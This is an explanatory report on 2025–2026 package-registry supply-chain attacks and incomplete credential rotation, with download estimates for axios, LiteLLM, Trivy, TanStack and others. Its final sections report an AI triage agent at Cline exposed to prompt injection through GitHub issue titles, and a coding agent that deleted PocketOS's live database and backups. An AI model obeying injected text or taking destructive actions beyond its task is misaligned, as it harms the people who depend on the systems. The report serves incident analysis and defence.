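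Huntress also found that the 1.x workflow received both a stored token and a temporary identity, and says that npm uses the token when it has both. By that account, no release had actually used trusted publishing. Datadog's evidence suggests otherwise, because npm had recorded 1.14.0 as a trusted release. The two firms agree that a long-lived token still existed, and the maintainer confirmed that the 0.x versions relied on one.

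The malicious version had no provenance attestation, although the previous release had one. VentureBeat points out that npm had no rule to reject such a release, even from a project that normally supplied attestations. Users could have checked for the attestation, but few installation tools do so by default.

If npm had refused releases from the maintainer's personal credentials, the attacker, who controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, might have published through the trusted workflow instead. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), an essay by a Node.js maintainer whom the same campaign targeted, argues that a malicious release made this way would have carried a valid attestation. The axios attacker did not do this, but the reasoning is sound because an attestation cannot establish that the maintainer was in control of the account.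 Still, publishing through the repository would have left a public change that another maintainer might have spotted. The essay recommends requiring a second maintainer's approval for every release of the most downloaded packages.

### LiteLLM and its two download counts

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call many companies' language models through a single interface. Many AI agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions using a credential that had leaked through a compromised tool in the project's automated jobs.

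*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, the company Dholakia and Jaff run, had stored its release credentials. Every step of its automated jobs shared one environment, which held long-lived secrets for publishing to PyPI and publishing container images. The leak therefore put more than the Python package at risk, although the attacker is known to have changed only the package. The company's official container image pinned its dependencies and remained safe.

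PyPI's *Incident Report* counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. A user first reported them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined them 1 hour and 12 minutes later. After rounding, the exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes, about 1.5% of a week. PyPI used LiteLLM's usual traffic of 15 to 20 million installations a week to estimate what share of installations these downloads represented.

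| Usual installations | Per minute | Over 152 minutes | 119,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million a week | about 1,490 | about 226,000 | 53% |
| 20 million a week | about 1,980 | about 302,000 | 39% |

PyPI rounds the result to 40% to 50% and concludes that this share of installations was unpinned and fetched the newest version. The estimate relies on the assumption that traffic during the window matched the weekly average. The attack took place on a Tuesday, so if more people install software on weekdays than at weekends, the true share was lower.

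FutureSearch's earlier *LiteLLM Hack* reached a very different count, finding 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes from PyPI's public download logs. FutureSearch, a company whose engineer had reported the attack, assumed that PyPI quarantined the versions at 11:25 UTC. LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026) also described the window as about 40 minutes long.

The engineer's own log contradicts both. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the engineer could still download a malicious version at 11:58 and emailed PyPI then. That was 1 hour and 19 minutes after the attacker uploaded the first version at 10:39, and exactly when PyPI received its first report. The quarantine must then have come at about 13:10.

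FutureSearch therefore counted only the first 46 minutes of a 152-minute window. The two download counts are compatible, and together they imply about 72,000 more downloads in the remaining 106 minutes. The pace fell from about 1,020 downloads a minute to about 680, perhaps partly because the engineer published a warning at 12:02. Somebody who installed LiteLLM at noon and trusted the 46-minute figure would have wrongly concluded that they were safe. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate, telling anyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

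FutureSearch also looked at the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Another 209 had pinned a safe version, and 74 had set an upper limit that excluded the malicious ones. The 88% is much higher than PyPI's 40% to 50% because PyPI's figure is based on what people and automated jobs actually downloaded, not on what packages would accept. Lock files probably account for much of the gap. This fits FutureSearch's logs, in which downloads of safe versions came disproportionately through uv, an installation tool that uses lock files.

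There is no public count of the machines that lost credentials, but the engineer's laptop is one detailed case. An add-on for an AI coding tool depended on LiteLLM, and the tool automatically fetched the second malicious version six minutes after its release. The code searched for login keys, cloud credentials and passwords. A mistake in the code also made it start thousands of copies of itself, which froze the laptop. The engineer investigated with an AI coding agent, which first blamed a fault in ordinary tools and identified the malware 27 minutes into the investigation. Without the mistake in the malware, the exposure window would probably have been longer.

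### Rate, window and unpinned share

PyPI's calculation can be turned around to estimate how many times people will download a malicious version:

downloads of the malicious version ≈ installations per minute × minutes available × share that fetches the newest version

For LiteLLM, 1,700 installations a minute over 152 minutes, with 46% fetching the newest version, gives about 119,000 downloads. This can't test the estimate, because the 46% was itself calculated from the 119,000. A better check is FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads in the logs for the first 46 minutes, when the same rate and share give about 36,000. The estimate is about a quarter too low, which is close enough to judge whether an incident involved thousands of downloads or millions.

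The table applies the first two factors to all three incidents.

| Incident | Usual downloads a week | Window | All downloads at the usual pace | What somebody counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk, debug and related packages | over 2 billion | about 2 hours | about 24 million | malicious code in at least 10% of cloud environments |
| Axios | about 100 million | about 3 hours | about 1.8 million | 135 machines at one firm's customers |
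| LiteLLM | 15 to 20 million | 2 hours 32 minutes | 226,000 to 302,000 | over 119,000 downloads of malicious versions |

Only the LiteLLM incident has a count in the same unit as the estimate. If 40% to 50% of axios installations had also fetched the newest version, people and automated jobs would have downloaded the malicious versions roughly 700,000 to 900,000 times. The real number was probably lower, because npm writes a lock file by default and Python's standard installation tool does not. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, noted that companies whose lock files pinned the axios version were protected. The 24 million downloads in the chalk incident represent far fewer projects, because one installation often fetches several of those packages.

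Axios is usually installed about 15,000 times every 89 seconds, so somebody was almost certain to install a malicious version before any person could react. A faster response reduces the number of later victims but does little for the earliest ones. Pinning and install delays help them by reducing the share of people who fetch a new version immediately.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every download equally, although a machine that holds secrets is far more valuable to an attacker than one that doesn't. One of the automated jobs that downloaded the malicious axios was part of OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm who made a program, so a thief who copied one of OpenAI's could pass off malware as the company's software. According to Adventures in Nodeland, OpenAI replaced the certificates for ChatGPT Desktop,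 Codex and Atlas, and older versions of those applications were to stop working after 8 May.

Not every download runs the malicious code. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads, of which 14,532 were of the first hijacked LiteLLM version, whose malicious code ran only if a program used the library's gateway feature. The malicious code in chalk could run in many browsers and still find nothing to steal.

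Exposure can continue after the registry removes a hijacked package. Wiz warned that a website built with a malicious version of chalk would keep sending the malicious code to visitors until somebody rebuilt the site, and that browsers and content delivery networks could hold copies for longer. A company's private copy of the registry may also keep a version that the public registry has deleted.

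Removing a hijacked package does not cancel stolen credentials. The FutureSearch engineer had to replace login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords after a few minutes of exposure. Attackers can also use a stolen publishing credential to start another attack, as happened to LiteLLM. The new attack has its own installation rate, window and unpinned share.

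## Incident reports of one credential leading to others

Attackers published the malicious LiteLLM releases with a credential that leaked from an automated job running Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known security flaws. Installing LiteLLM does not install Trivy, so LiteLLM's users could not have spotted the risk from a list of its dependencies. The attackers had reached Trivy with access left over from an earlier theft, after Trivy's developers had replaced the credentials they thought were at risk.

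### How damage outruns the dependency graph

Credentials stolen from an infected computer can open packages that have no connection to the one that brought in the malicious code.

In the earlier five-package registry, a thief with Ana's account could affect a, b, c, d and e. Suppose Dora installs d for a personal project, on a laptop that also holds her token for two packages of her own, x and y, which have no dependencies. Installing d also installs a malicious version of a, and the attacker uses Dora's token to publish malicious versions of x and y. Ana's maintainer reach is still c, d and e, however many users Dora's packages have.

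Finding the full blast radius therefore takes two steps, repeated until they add nothing new:

1. Find every machine that runs something the attacker can change.
2. Add everything that the credentials on those machines can change.

The dependency-graph studies help with step 1 for packages. Step 2 requires knowing which credentials each machine holds. That information is private, so nobody can calculate the result in advance. Step 2 can also lead outside the registry, because many stolen credentials open cloud accounts or private repositories.

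### Trivy's two incomplete clean-ups

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a token with broad rights from Trivy's automated jobs in late February 2026. Aqua, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

On 19 March attackers used that remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered two GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps that other projects include in their workflows. Workflows usually refer to an Action by a version label, which can be moved to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one Action and all seven on the other to malicious code. Projects that used those labels ran the malicious code without changing anything themselves, and their scans still finished normally. Projects that specified an exact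 revision kept running the original code.

Aqua says its team contained the attack at 20:38 UTC, about three hours after it began. But according to Aqua's own list of exposure times, the malicious program was available until 21:42, and one of the altered Actions until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attackers changed it.

This second clean-up was incomplete too. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), named after the attacking group, traces some of that day's activity to a service account (an account that software uses) that investigators had not previously thought was compromised. The account touched 43 repositories.

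The failure on 1 March has two explanations, which call for different remedies. One, from the security company CloudSEK, is that the rotation missed a user and a token. The attackers were still using that token on 19 March, and a complete list of credentials would have revealed the omission.

The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), attributes the failure to a rotation that took a few days and did not revoke all the credentials at once. Suppose token B can read the place where a project stores token A. If the team replaces A on Monday and B on Wednesday, a thief who holds B can copy the new A on Tuesday. Even with a complete list of credentials, the team could prevent this only by cancelling them all before issuing new ones, which would stop all automated work in the meantime. The record mentions such copying only as a possibility, so the token that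 CloudSEK describes is the better-supported cause.

Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds those in separate systems with separate credentials, and it adopts new versions of the free Trivy only after a delay and a review.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx, LiteLLM and the European Commission

Trivy was useful to the attackers because it ran inside other organisations' automated jobs, where those organisations' credentials were available. Within five days, the attackers had used what they found there against at least three other organisations.

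On 23 March, attackers changed two GitHub Actions workflows belonging to the security company Checkmarx and published malicious versions of two of its code editor plugins, according to Checkmarx (2026). The company believes the attackers probably got the credentials they used from the Trivy attack.

The attack reached LiteLLM next, on 24 March, 4 days and 17 hours after the attack on Trivy began. In LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaff say that its security scan fetched Trivy without pinning the version, and that the malicious version could read the publishing credentials in the scan's environment. Their account leaves out Checkmarx's KICS, so Checkmarx and LiteLLM appear to be separate branches from Trivy, although the campaign is usually summarized as running from Trivy through KICS to LiteLLM.

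The last step in the chain leading to LiteLLM is still partly inferred. CloudSEK notes that nobody has published a record of the job that ran the malicious Trivy, the token it exposed or the login to PyPI that followed. The Hacker News (2026) found that published reports also disagreed about how the releases reached PyPI. CloudSEK had written that LiteLLM's own build system published them, while LiteLLM described a direct upload that bypassed its usual workflow. An advisory from the Python Packaging Authority, the volunteer group that maintains Python's packaging tools, supports a direct upload with a stolen token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that LiteLLM had also suspected that a maintainer's PyPI account was compromised, which would have given the attackers more access than a token.

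LiteLLM replaced or deleted every credential it thought was affected, along with others stored nearby. It also replaced its maintainers' accounts, paused releases and removed about 6,000 old branches from its repository.

CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, reports that an attacker used Trivy to obtain a key to one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The key gave control of other Commission accounts. The first alerts came five days later, on 24 March, and data belonging to at least 29 other EU bodies may be affected. The attacker took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, according to The Hacker News.

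Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) describes how the attacker also used the stolen key to create a new one for an existing user. Cancelling only the stolen key would have left the new one working, so rotation has to cover credentials the attacker created as well as those the attacker stole.

The attack returned to a package registry through stolen npm tokens. Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* reports that a self-spreading program used tokens stolen in the same campaign to infect at least 66 npm packages.

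### How many organisations lost credentials

In August 2026 three security companies published estimates of how many organisations the campaign had exposed. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500, Hudson Rock 2,488 and SOCRadar 2,188. All three appear to have used the same material, about 434,000 files that the attackers had copied from other organisations' automated jobs, so the similar counts are not independent confirmation.

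Most of the work was identifying which organisations the files belonged to. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it obtained the files from confidential sources and matched them to organisations using details of the machine that ran each job and the email domains of people who had changed the code. It rated a match high-confidence only if the organisation's own domain appeared, and no higher than medium if it had only a repository name. It then identified the owner again from the job's logs and withheld the result if the two checks disagreed.

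Hudson Rock could match only 118,829 of its 433,909 files (27%) to a company's domain, according to CyberInsider (2026). Some of the other files contain credentials but don't identify the owner, which would make the count too low. A file can also point to a parent company when the machine belonged to a subsidiary. SOCRadar rated 56% of its 2,188 records as high-confidence, 39% as medium and 6% as low.

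None of these figures is a count of victims in the ordinary sense. A match means that the attackers probably held a file from one of an organisation's automated jobs, and it gives no evidence that they used anything in it. Some files held no usable secret at all. SOCRadar's list includes one large company with 2,242 recorded job runs and no secrets, and another with 3,459 secrets that came from just six files. The secrets counted also vary a great deal in value:

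| Type of credential | Organisations exposing it, of 2,188 |
|---|---|
| Login tokens for web services | 1,001 |
| Private keys | 481 |
| Amazon cloud keys | 321 |
| GitLab tokens | 309 |
| GitHub tokens, older type | 184 |
| OpenAI keys | 157 |
| Docker tokens | 55 |

Many login tokens expire within hours, whereas an Amazon key or a private key usually works until somebody cancels it.

Early coverage blamed LiteLLM for the whole total. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* also described the 434,000 files as 434,000 affected pipelines, although CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it had not established how many distinct jobs the files came from. SOCRadar then examined the dates and found that the earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers altered Trivy's Actions. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95%) appear before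 the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Two days after its first report, SecurityWeek (2026) effectively corrected it by publishing another with a headline that blamed Trivy instead of LiteLLM.

The files come from automated jobs, so they probably include none from a laptop like the FutureSearch engineer's. The 95% therefore does not show that the LiteLLM releases did little harm. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, has confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it.

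### The npm worms of 2025

A worm is a malicious program that spreads without further help from its author. An npm worm automates both steps of the blast-radius calculation by stealing publishing credentials from the machines where it runs, then adding itself to the packages those credentials can publish.

The first large incident of this kind, known as Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reported over 500 compromised packages. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day by Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), reported over 180. Both agencies took their figures from security companies, so the gap shows how much the total depended on whose list an agency used.

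The Singapore alert traces the start of the worm to tinycolor, a package for working with colours. The worm later reached packages published by CrowdStrike, a large security company. Someone studying the dependencies of a colour library would have had little reason to expect that. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, lists CrowdStrike's npm account as allegedly compromised.

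A more destructive version followed in November 2025. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, describes it as spreading through compromised maintainer accounts. BeyondMachines lists affected packages from Zapier (web application integration), PostHog (website analytics) and Postman (API testing), along with hundreds of smaller packages from these and other publishers. The three companies make unrelated products, but each had somebody's credentials on an infected machine.

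### TanStack and the valid attestations

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to TanStack's postmortem, as summarised in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The most popular of these packages had about 12.7 million downloads a week.

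In the TanStack npm compromise, the attacker took control of the project's release workflow while it was running, without ever having a maintainer's npm credentials. The packages went out with valid provenance attestations (GDS K S, 2026, *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*).

The attack got past the protections most often recommended to developers. The workflow used a temporary identity, so there was no stored token to steal. Two-factor authentication on the maintainers' accounts could not have stopped the releases, because npm does not require a second factor from a trusted workflow. A short lifetime is also little protection when a credential can publish 84 versions in six minutes.

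The attestations were accurate, since TanStack's own workflow had published those versions. In the axios attack, a missing attestation was a clue that someone had bypassed the workflow, but a user who made the same check on TanStack's packages would have found nothing wrong.

The workflow's identity limited the first stage. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*, which also draws on the postmortem, reports that the attack affected only packages released from one repository. TanStack's other well-known libraries, such as Query and Table, are released from elsewhere and were not affected. If the attacker had stolen a maintainer's token for all packages, they could probably have compromised those libraries too.

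According to devtake's account of the postmortem, seven people could publish TanStack's packages, an attacker would have needed only one of their accounts, and TanStack is reducing the number of publishers. That makes a stolen account less likely, but it would not have prevented the workflow takeover. TanStack had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders. npm would not let it delete the malicious versions immediately because other packages depended on them, and people could still download the files for hours.

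By then the worm was spreading. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reports at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by 12 May. The total may include TanStack's own 42 packages, and NewMaxx warns that it varied between trackers and was still changing. It included 65 packages from UiPath, an automation software company, and both npm and PyPI packages from Mistral AI, a language model developer. npm dependencies do not lead to PyPI packages, so a study of either registry alone would have left out part of the damage.

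### Keyv and 400 other packages

The largest recent wave began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. The attacker got in through the maintainer's GitHub account. The attacker then published malicious versions through the project's own release workflow, with valid attestations, according to *ChainDrop npm Supply Chain Attack Compromises Hundreds of Packages* (Dimitrov, 2026). A Node.js maintainer had warned of this in an essay written after the axios attack.

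SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* reports that the first group of infected packages consisted of 11 from keyv and a related family. Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, reports that keyv had over 600 million downloads in the previous month and that flat-cache, one of the related packages, had nearly 580 million.

The worm reached hundreds of other packages the same day. StepSecurity, a security company, counted 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Microsoft found more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers, while Aikido, another security company, found at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026). Aikido listed about twice as many packages as SecurityWeek but only 1,380 versions, far fewer than StepSecurity, so timing cannot explain the whole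 difference and the companies must have been counting differently.

After the first 11 packages, the worm mostly relied on stolen npm tokens. Microsoft observed that many of the malicious versions matched no change in any public repository, as expected from direct uploads with a token. The worm also checked whether each token could skip two-factor authentication.

The malicious code ran through npm's setup scripts, which npm 12 had stopped running by default a month earlier. The wave presumably spread through people and automated jobs that still used an older version or had chosen to allow the scripts. Microsoft's first recommendation was to update to npm 12.

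### Grafana Labs and the credential it missed

Grafana Labs makes widely used software for monitoring computer systems. One of its automated jobs ran the malicious TanStack code at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the attacker published the first version. The company noticed and rotated the credentials it thought the code could have exposed, but it missed one belonging to an automated account with access to its GitHub repositories. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes the consequences.

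| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:21, 11 May | Malicious code runs and credentials leak. Grafana Labs rotates those it knows about |
| 07:21, 14 May | The intruder uses the missed credential to change code |
| 13:28, 14 May | The intruder starts copying repositories |
| 20:57, 15 May | The intruder publishes a ransom demand |
| 08:30, 16 May | The security team learns of the demand |
| 17:39, 16 May | The team confirms the intrusion |
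| 21:10, 16 May | The team finishes suspending all GitHub applications |
| 23:23, 17 May | The team finishes replacing the last credential the intruder might have reached |
| 03:08, 18 May | A freeze on non-critical code changes begins |
| 10:58, 26 May | The freeze starts to lift |

The missed credential went unused for 60 hours, so rechecking the list during that time could have prevented the theft. The company found out 43 hours after the intruder started copying repositories, from the ransom demand rather than its own monitoring. By then the intruder had copied the whole collection.

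Much of that code was already public, because Grafana's main products are open source. The private repositories held internal tools, some features of the company's cloud service and operational information, including the names and email addresses of business contacts. Grafana Labs refused to pay, citing the FBI's guidance.

The review lists the work involved but gives no cost in money. Staff carried out 1,500 security reviews of proposed code changes and another 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository. They scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 GitHub applications, removing several and reducing the permissions of others. Most code changes stopped for more than eight days. The company then assigned its engineers to security work from 25 May to 2 June, partly to move its repositories to short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. It also hired Mandiant, a security company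 owned by Google, which finished a separate investigation on 18 June.

The audits found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems or to the cloud service. The company also concluded that its Docker Hub credentials, which an attacker could have used to publish software that customers run, had not been compromised. Customers did not have to do anything.

The company states in its summary that nobody altered the codebase, but its timeline lists malicious changes on 14 May and the reversal of the intruder's changes on 17 May. Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in the production repositories whose code reaches users. This narrower conclusion is probably the one to rely on.

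### How long a missed credential stays useful

Grafana Labs, Aqua and Checkmarx all had a chance to end the damage early, and each left something working.

| Organisation | Clean-up | What still worked | Next known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua | 1 March | a token the team had not revoked | 19 March, 18 days later |
| Aqua | 19 March | Docker Hub credentials and a service account | 22 March, 3 days later |
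| Checkmarx | from 23 March | credentials from the March attack | 30 March, 7 days later |
| Grafana Labs | 11 May | an automated account's credential | 14 May, 60 hours later |

The incidents at Checkmarx continued the longest. On 22 April attackers used credentials left in a cache, a store of temporary copies, to publish malicious versions of KICS and several other tools. On 25 April criminals released data they had copied from the company's repositories on 30 March. On 9 May someone used an external service account to publish a malicious version of another Checkmarx plugin.

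Two of these three companies sell security products, so incomplete rotation is hard to attribute to inexperience. The table cannot show how often rotation fails, because a company that replaces every credential in time has no second incident to report, and many successes have probably gone unrecorded.

Buyers can use stolen credentials long after the theft. Trend Micro (2026) reports that a ransomware group began naming victims on 15 April, four weeks after the Trivy attack, with data it attributed to credentials from the campaign. In July the FBI warned that the attackers were likely to use the credentials long after the first intrusions, and advised organisations to replace every credential the affected machines could reach, whether or not they had seen misuse. In August SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of the campaign's data for sale.

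Replacing credentials quickly can be risky. The code in the August worm could stay on a computer and check whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. Microsoft found a destructive component meant to act when somebody revoked the token, whereas the security company Socket reported that the code only deleted its own files and stopped. If Microsoft is right, a victim who revokes the token before disconnecting the infected computer could lose data. Microsoft therefore recommends revoking credentials from a clean machine and rebuilding the infected one.

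## Incidents in which an AI agent held or could reach the credential

In February 2026 Cline, a company that makes an open-source AI coding tool, replaced its publishing credentials after a warning but missed one, as Aqua and Grafana Labs did. Eight days later somebody used the missed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Unlike in the earlier cases, the credentials had come within a stranger's reach through an AI agent, which Cline had set up to sort the bug reports and requests posted in its GitHub repository. Anybody who could post there could also influence what the agent did.

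### The agent that sorted issues at Cline

In most public GitHub repositories, anyone with an account can post an issue. On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, on each new issue. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could run commands and an issue's title could carry a prompt injection.

The agent's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change code. The job's only other secret was the language model's API key. Anyone reviewing these credentials would have expected misuse to cause some unwanted comments and charges for model use.

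The agent could reach much more than this list because its workflow shared a store of temporary files with another workflow, which built and published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly workflow held three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The last two distribute add-ons for code editors. Somebody who controlled the agent could use the shared files to affect the nightly build and get its tokens.

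In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding this weakness in late December and reporting it to Cline on 1 January. Khan tested it only on a private copy of the repository. After three more attempts to get an answer, Khan published the finding on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. For 50 days, anybody with a GitHub account could have published Cline, which a list of its maintainers would not have shown. Khan's report went unanswered for 39 of those days.

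The thief probably got in through the agent. Khan found unexplained failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with an attack, but wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had got in through the agent. Khan later presumed that whoever published the unauthorised version had used the same weakness. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, states as fact that the agent followed an instruction in an issue title. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says that this "reportedly" happened.

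### Why a nightly token could publish production releases

The tokens that published Cline's nightly builds, which were for testers, had the same power as the tokens for its regular releases. On the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, a token covers all of a publisher's add-ons, and Cline published its nightly and regular add-ons under one identity.

On npm, Cline could limit a token to a single package, but it released nightly and regular versions of its command-line program under the same package name. A nightly build on npm is just another version of the package with a different label, so a token that can publish nightly builds can also publish regular releases.

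In the five-package example, suppose Ana publishes nightly builds of package a under the same name, using a token that can publish only a. Few people install the nightly builds, but a thief could use the token to publish a regular version of a, which would reach c, d and e. If Ana released the nightly builds as a separate package with its own token, a thief who stole that token would reach only the people who install those builds. Khan recommended this kind of separation to Cline, along with a separate publishing account.

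Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to the production workflow, but the registries did not enforce it, so someone with a token could publish directly.

The three tokens also had very different audiences. Cline had announced more than five million installations of its editor add-on, and many editors install updates automatically. The command-line program had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report by the security company Socket, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the editor tokens clearly reached many more people. Cline successfully revoked both editor tokens, so only the command-line token, which had the smallest audience, remained active.

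### How the token survived the clean-up

Cline believed it had revoked its exposed npm token. On 9 February, however, the team had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked the page where npm lists an organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one did not appear there.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that no earlier token was still valid. It had also audited every release between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found nothing unauthorised.

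The audit could show that nobody had yet used the token to publish, but not whether the token still worked. Cline could have checked by trying the old token against npm. After the attack, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated "more carefully rather than treating our rotation as complete."

### Eight hours on npm

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it 14 minutes later. Cline released a corrected version at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 19:30, so almost all of the eight-hour window came after the first detection. The attack began at 3:26 a.m. on the US west coast, which may explain part of the delay. Deprecation warns users about a version but doesn't delete it, and the files were still available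 when Endor Labs wrote *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*.

StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, according to The Hacker News. Cline normally has about 90,000 downloads a week, or 4,300 in eight hours, so nearly everyone who downloaded it in that window seems to have received the bad version, though the estimate and the weekly figure are both rough. The share for LiteLLM in March was 40% to 50%. Cline's was probably higher because people usually install a command-line tool by name, without a lock file, and get the newest version. The grith.ai headline refers to 4,000 developers' machines, which overstates the evidence because the estimate counts downloads, including some by automated jobs and security scanners.

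The attacker's only change to the package was a setup script that installed the AI agent OpenClaw. Cline's own program was identical to the previous version. A researcher at Endor Labs judged the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, and Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed. Nobody has established who did it or why.

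As with chalk, the credential could reach more than the small loss suggests, because Cline's users give the program access to their source code and often to their credentials.

Cline did not restore the agent's workflow. It stopped its publishing workflows from using shared temporary files, promised to answer security reports promptly, and moved npm releases to trusted publishing.

Accounts differ on whether that last step was new. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places it after the incident. But StepSecurity found npm records showing that a trusted workflow had published earlier Cline versions with provenance attestations, whereas version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had none. Cline may have used trusted publishing for some releases and kept a token for others, which would be the same arrangement as at axios.

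### The token in LiteLLM's agent platform

In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM for the second time that year. This time the first stolen credential came from LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents, which needed a GitHub token so that the agents could propose code changes there. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the stored token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and that nobody had restricted its permissions.

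The agents needed permission only to propose changes in certain repositories, but the token gave full control of all the company's repositories. GitHub did not require a second factor for sensitive actions taken with the token.

On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and identified the exposed keys that it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to take the owner's token from the platform, without having to trick an agent. The longest such gap in the Aqua, Checkmarx and Grafana Labs incidents was 18 days.

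The attacker used the owner's token to get others, including those of two engineers, and on 21 October released the malicious version through LiteLLM's pipeline. Normally one engineer starts a release and a special account, usable only from a physical device in the company's office, approves it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version together, and the attacker could meet this requirement alone with the two engineers' tokens. Wang adds that the stricter rule might not have helped, because anyone with an owner's token can loosen it.

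The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. Copies in Docker's registry stayed up for almost an hour longer, while the company woke the few people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

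LiteLLM responded more drastically than it had in March. It removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted, and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including tokens it did not think the attacker had seen. This is slower and more disruptive than replacing only the suspected credentials, but it does not depend on identifying them correctly.

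### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, with no attacker involved, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

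TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) explains how an agent destroyed PocketOS's live data with one bad decision, to send a deletion request. The error began in staging, a test copy of the system, but the agent could use a token that also worked on the live system. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The deletion also removed the backups, because they were stored on the same volume, or virtual disk, as the data. If the token had worked only in staging, the same decision could at worst have deleted PocketOS's test data.

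Crane put more blame on these surrounding systems than on the model. Crane's customers had just lost their records, which gave Crane reason to blame suppliers, but the technical points do not depend on who was at fault. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

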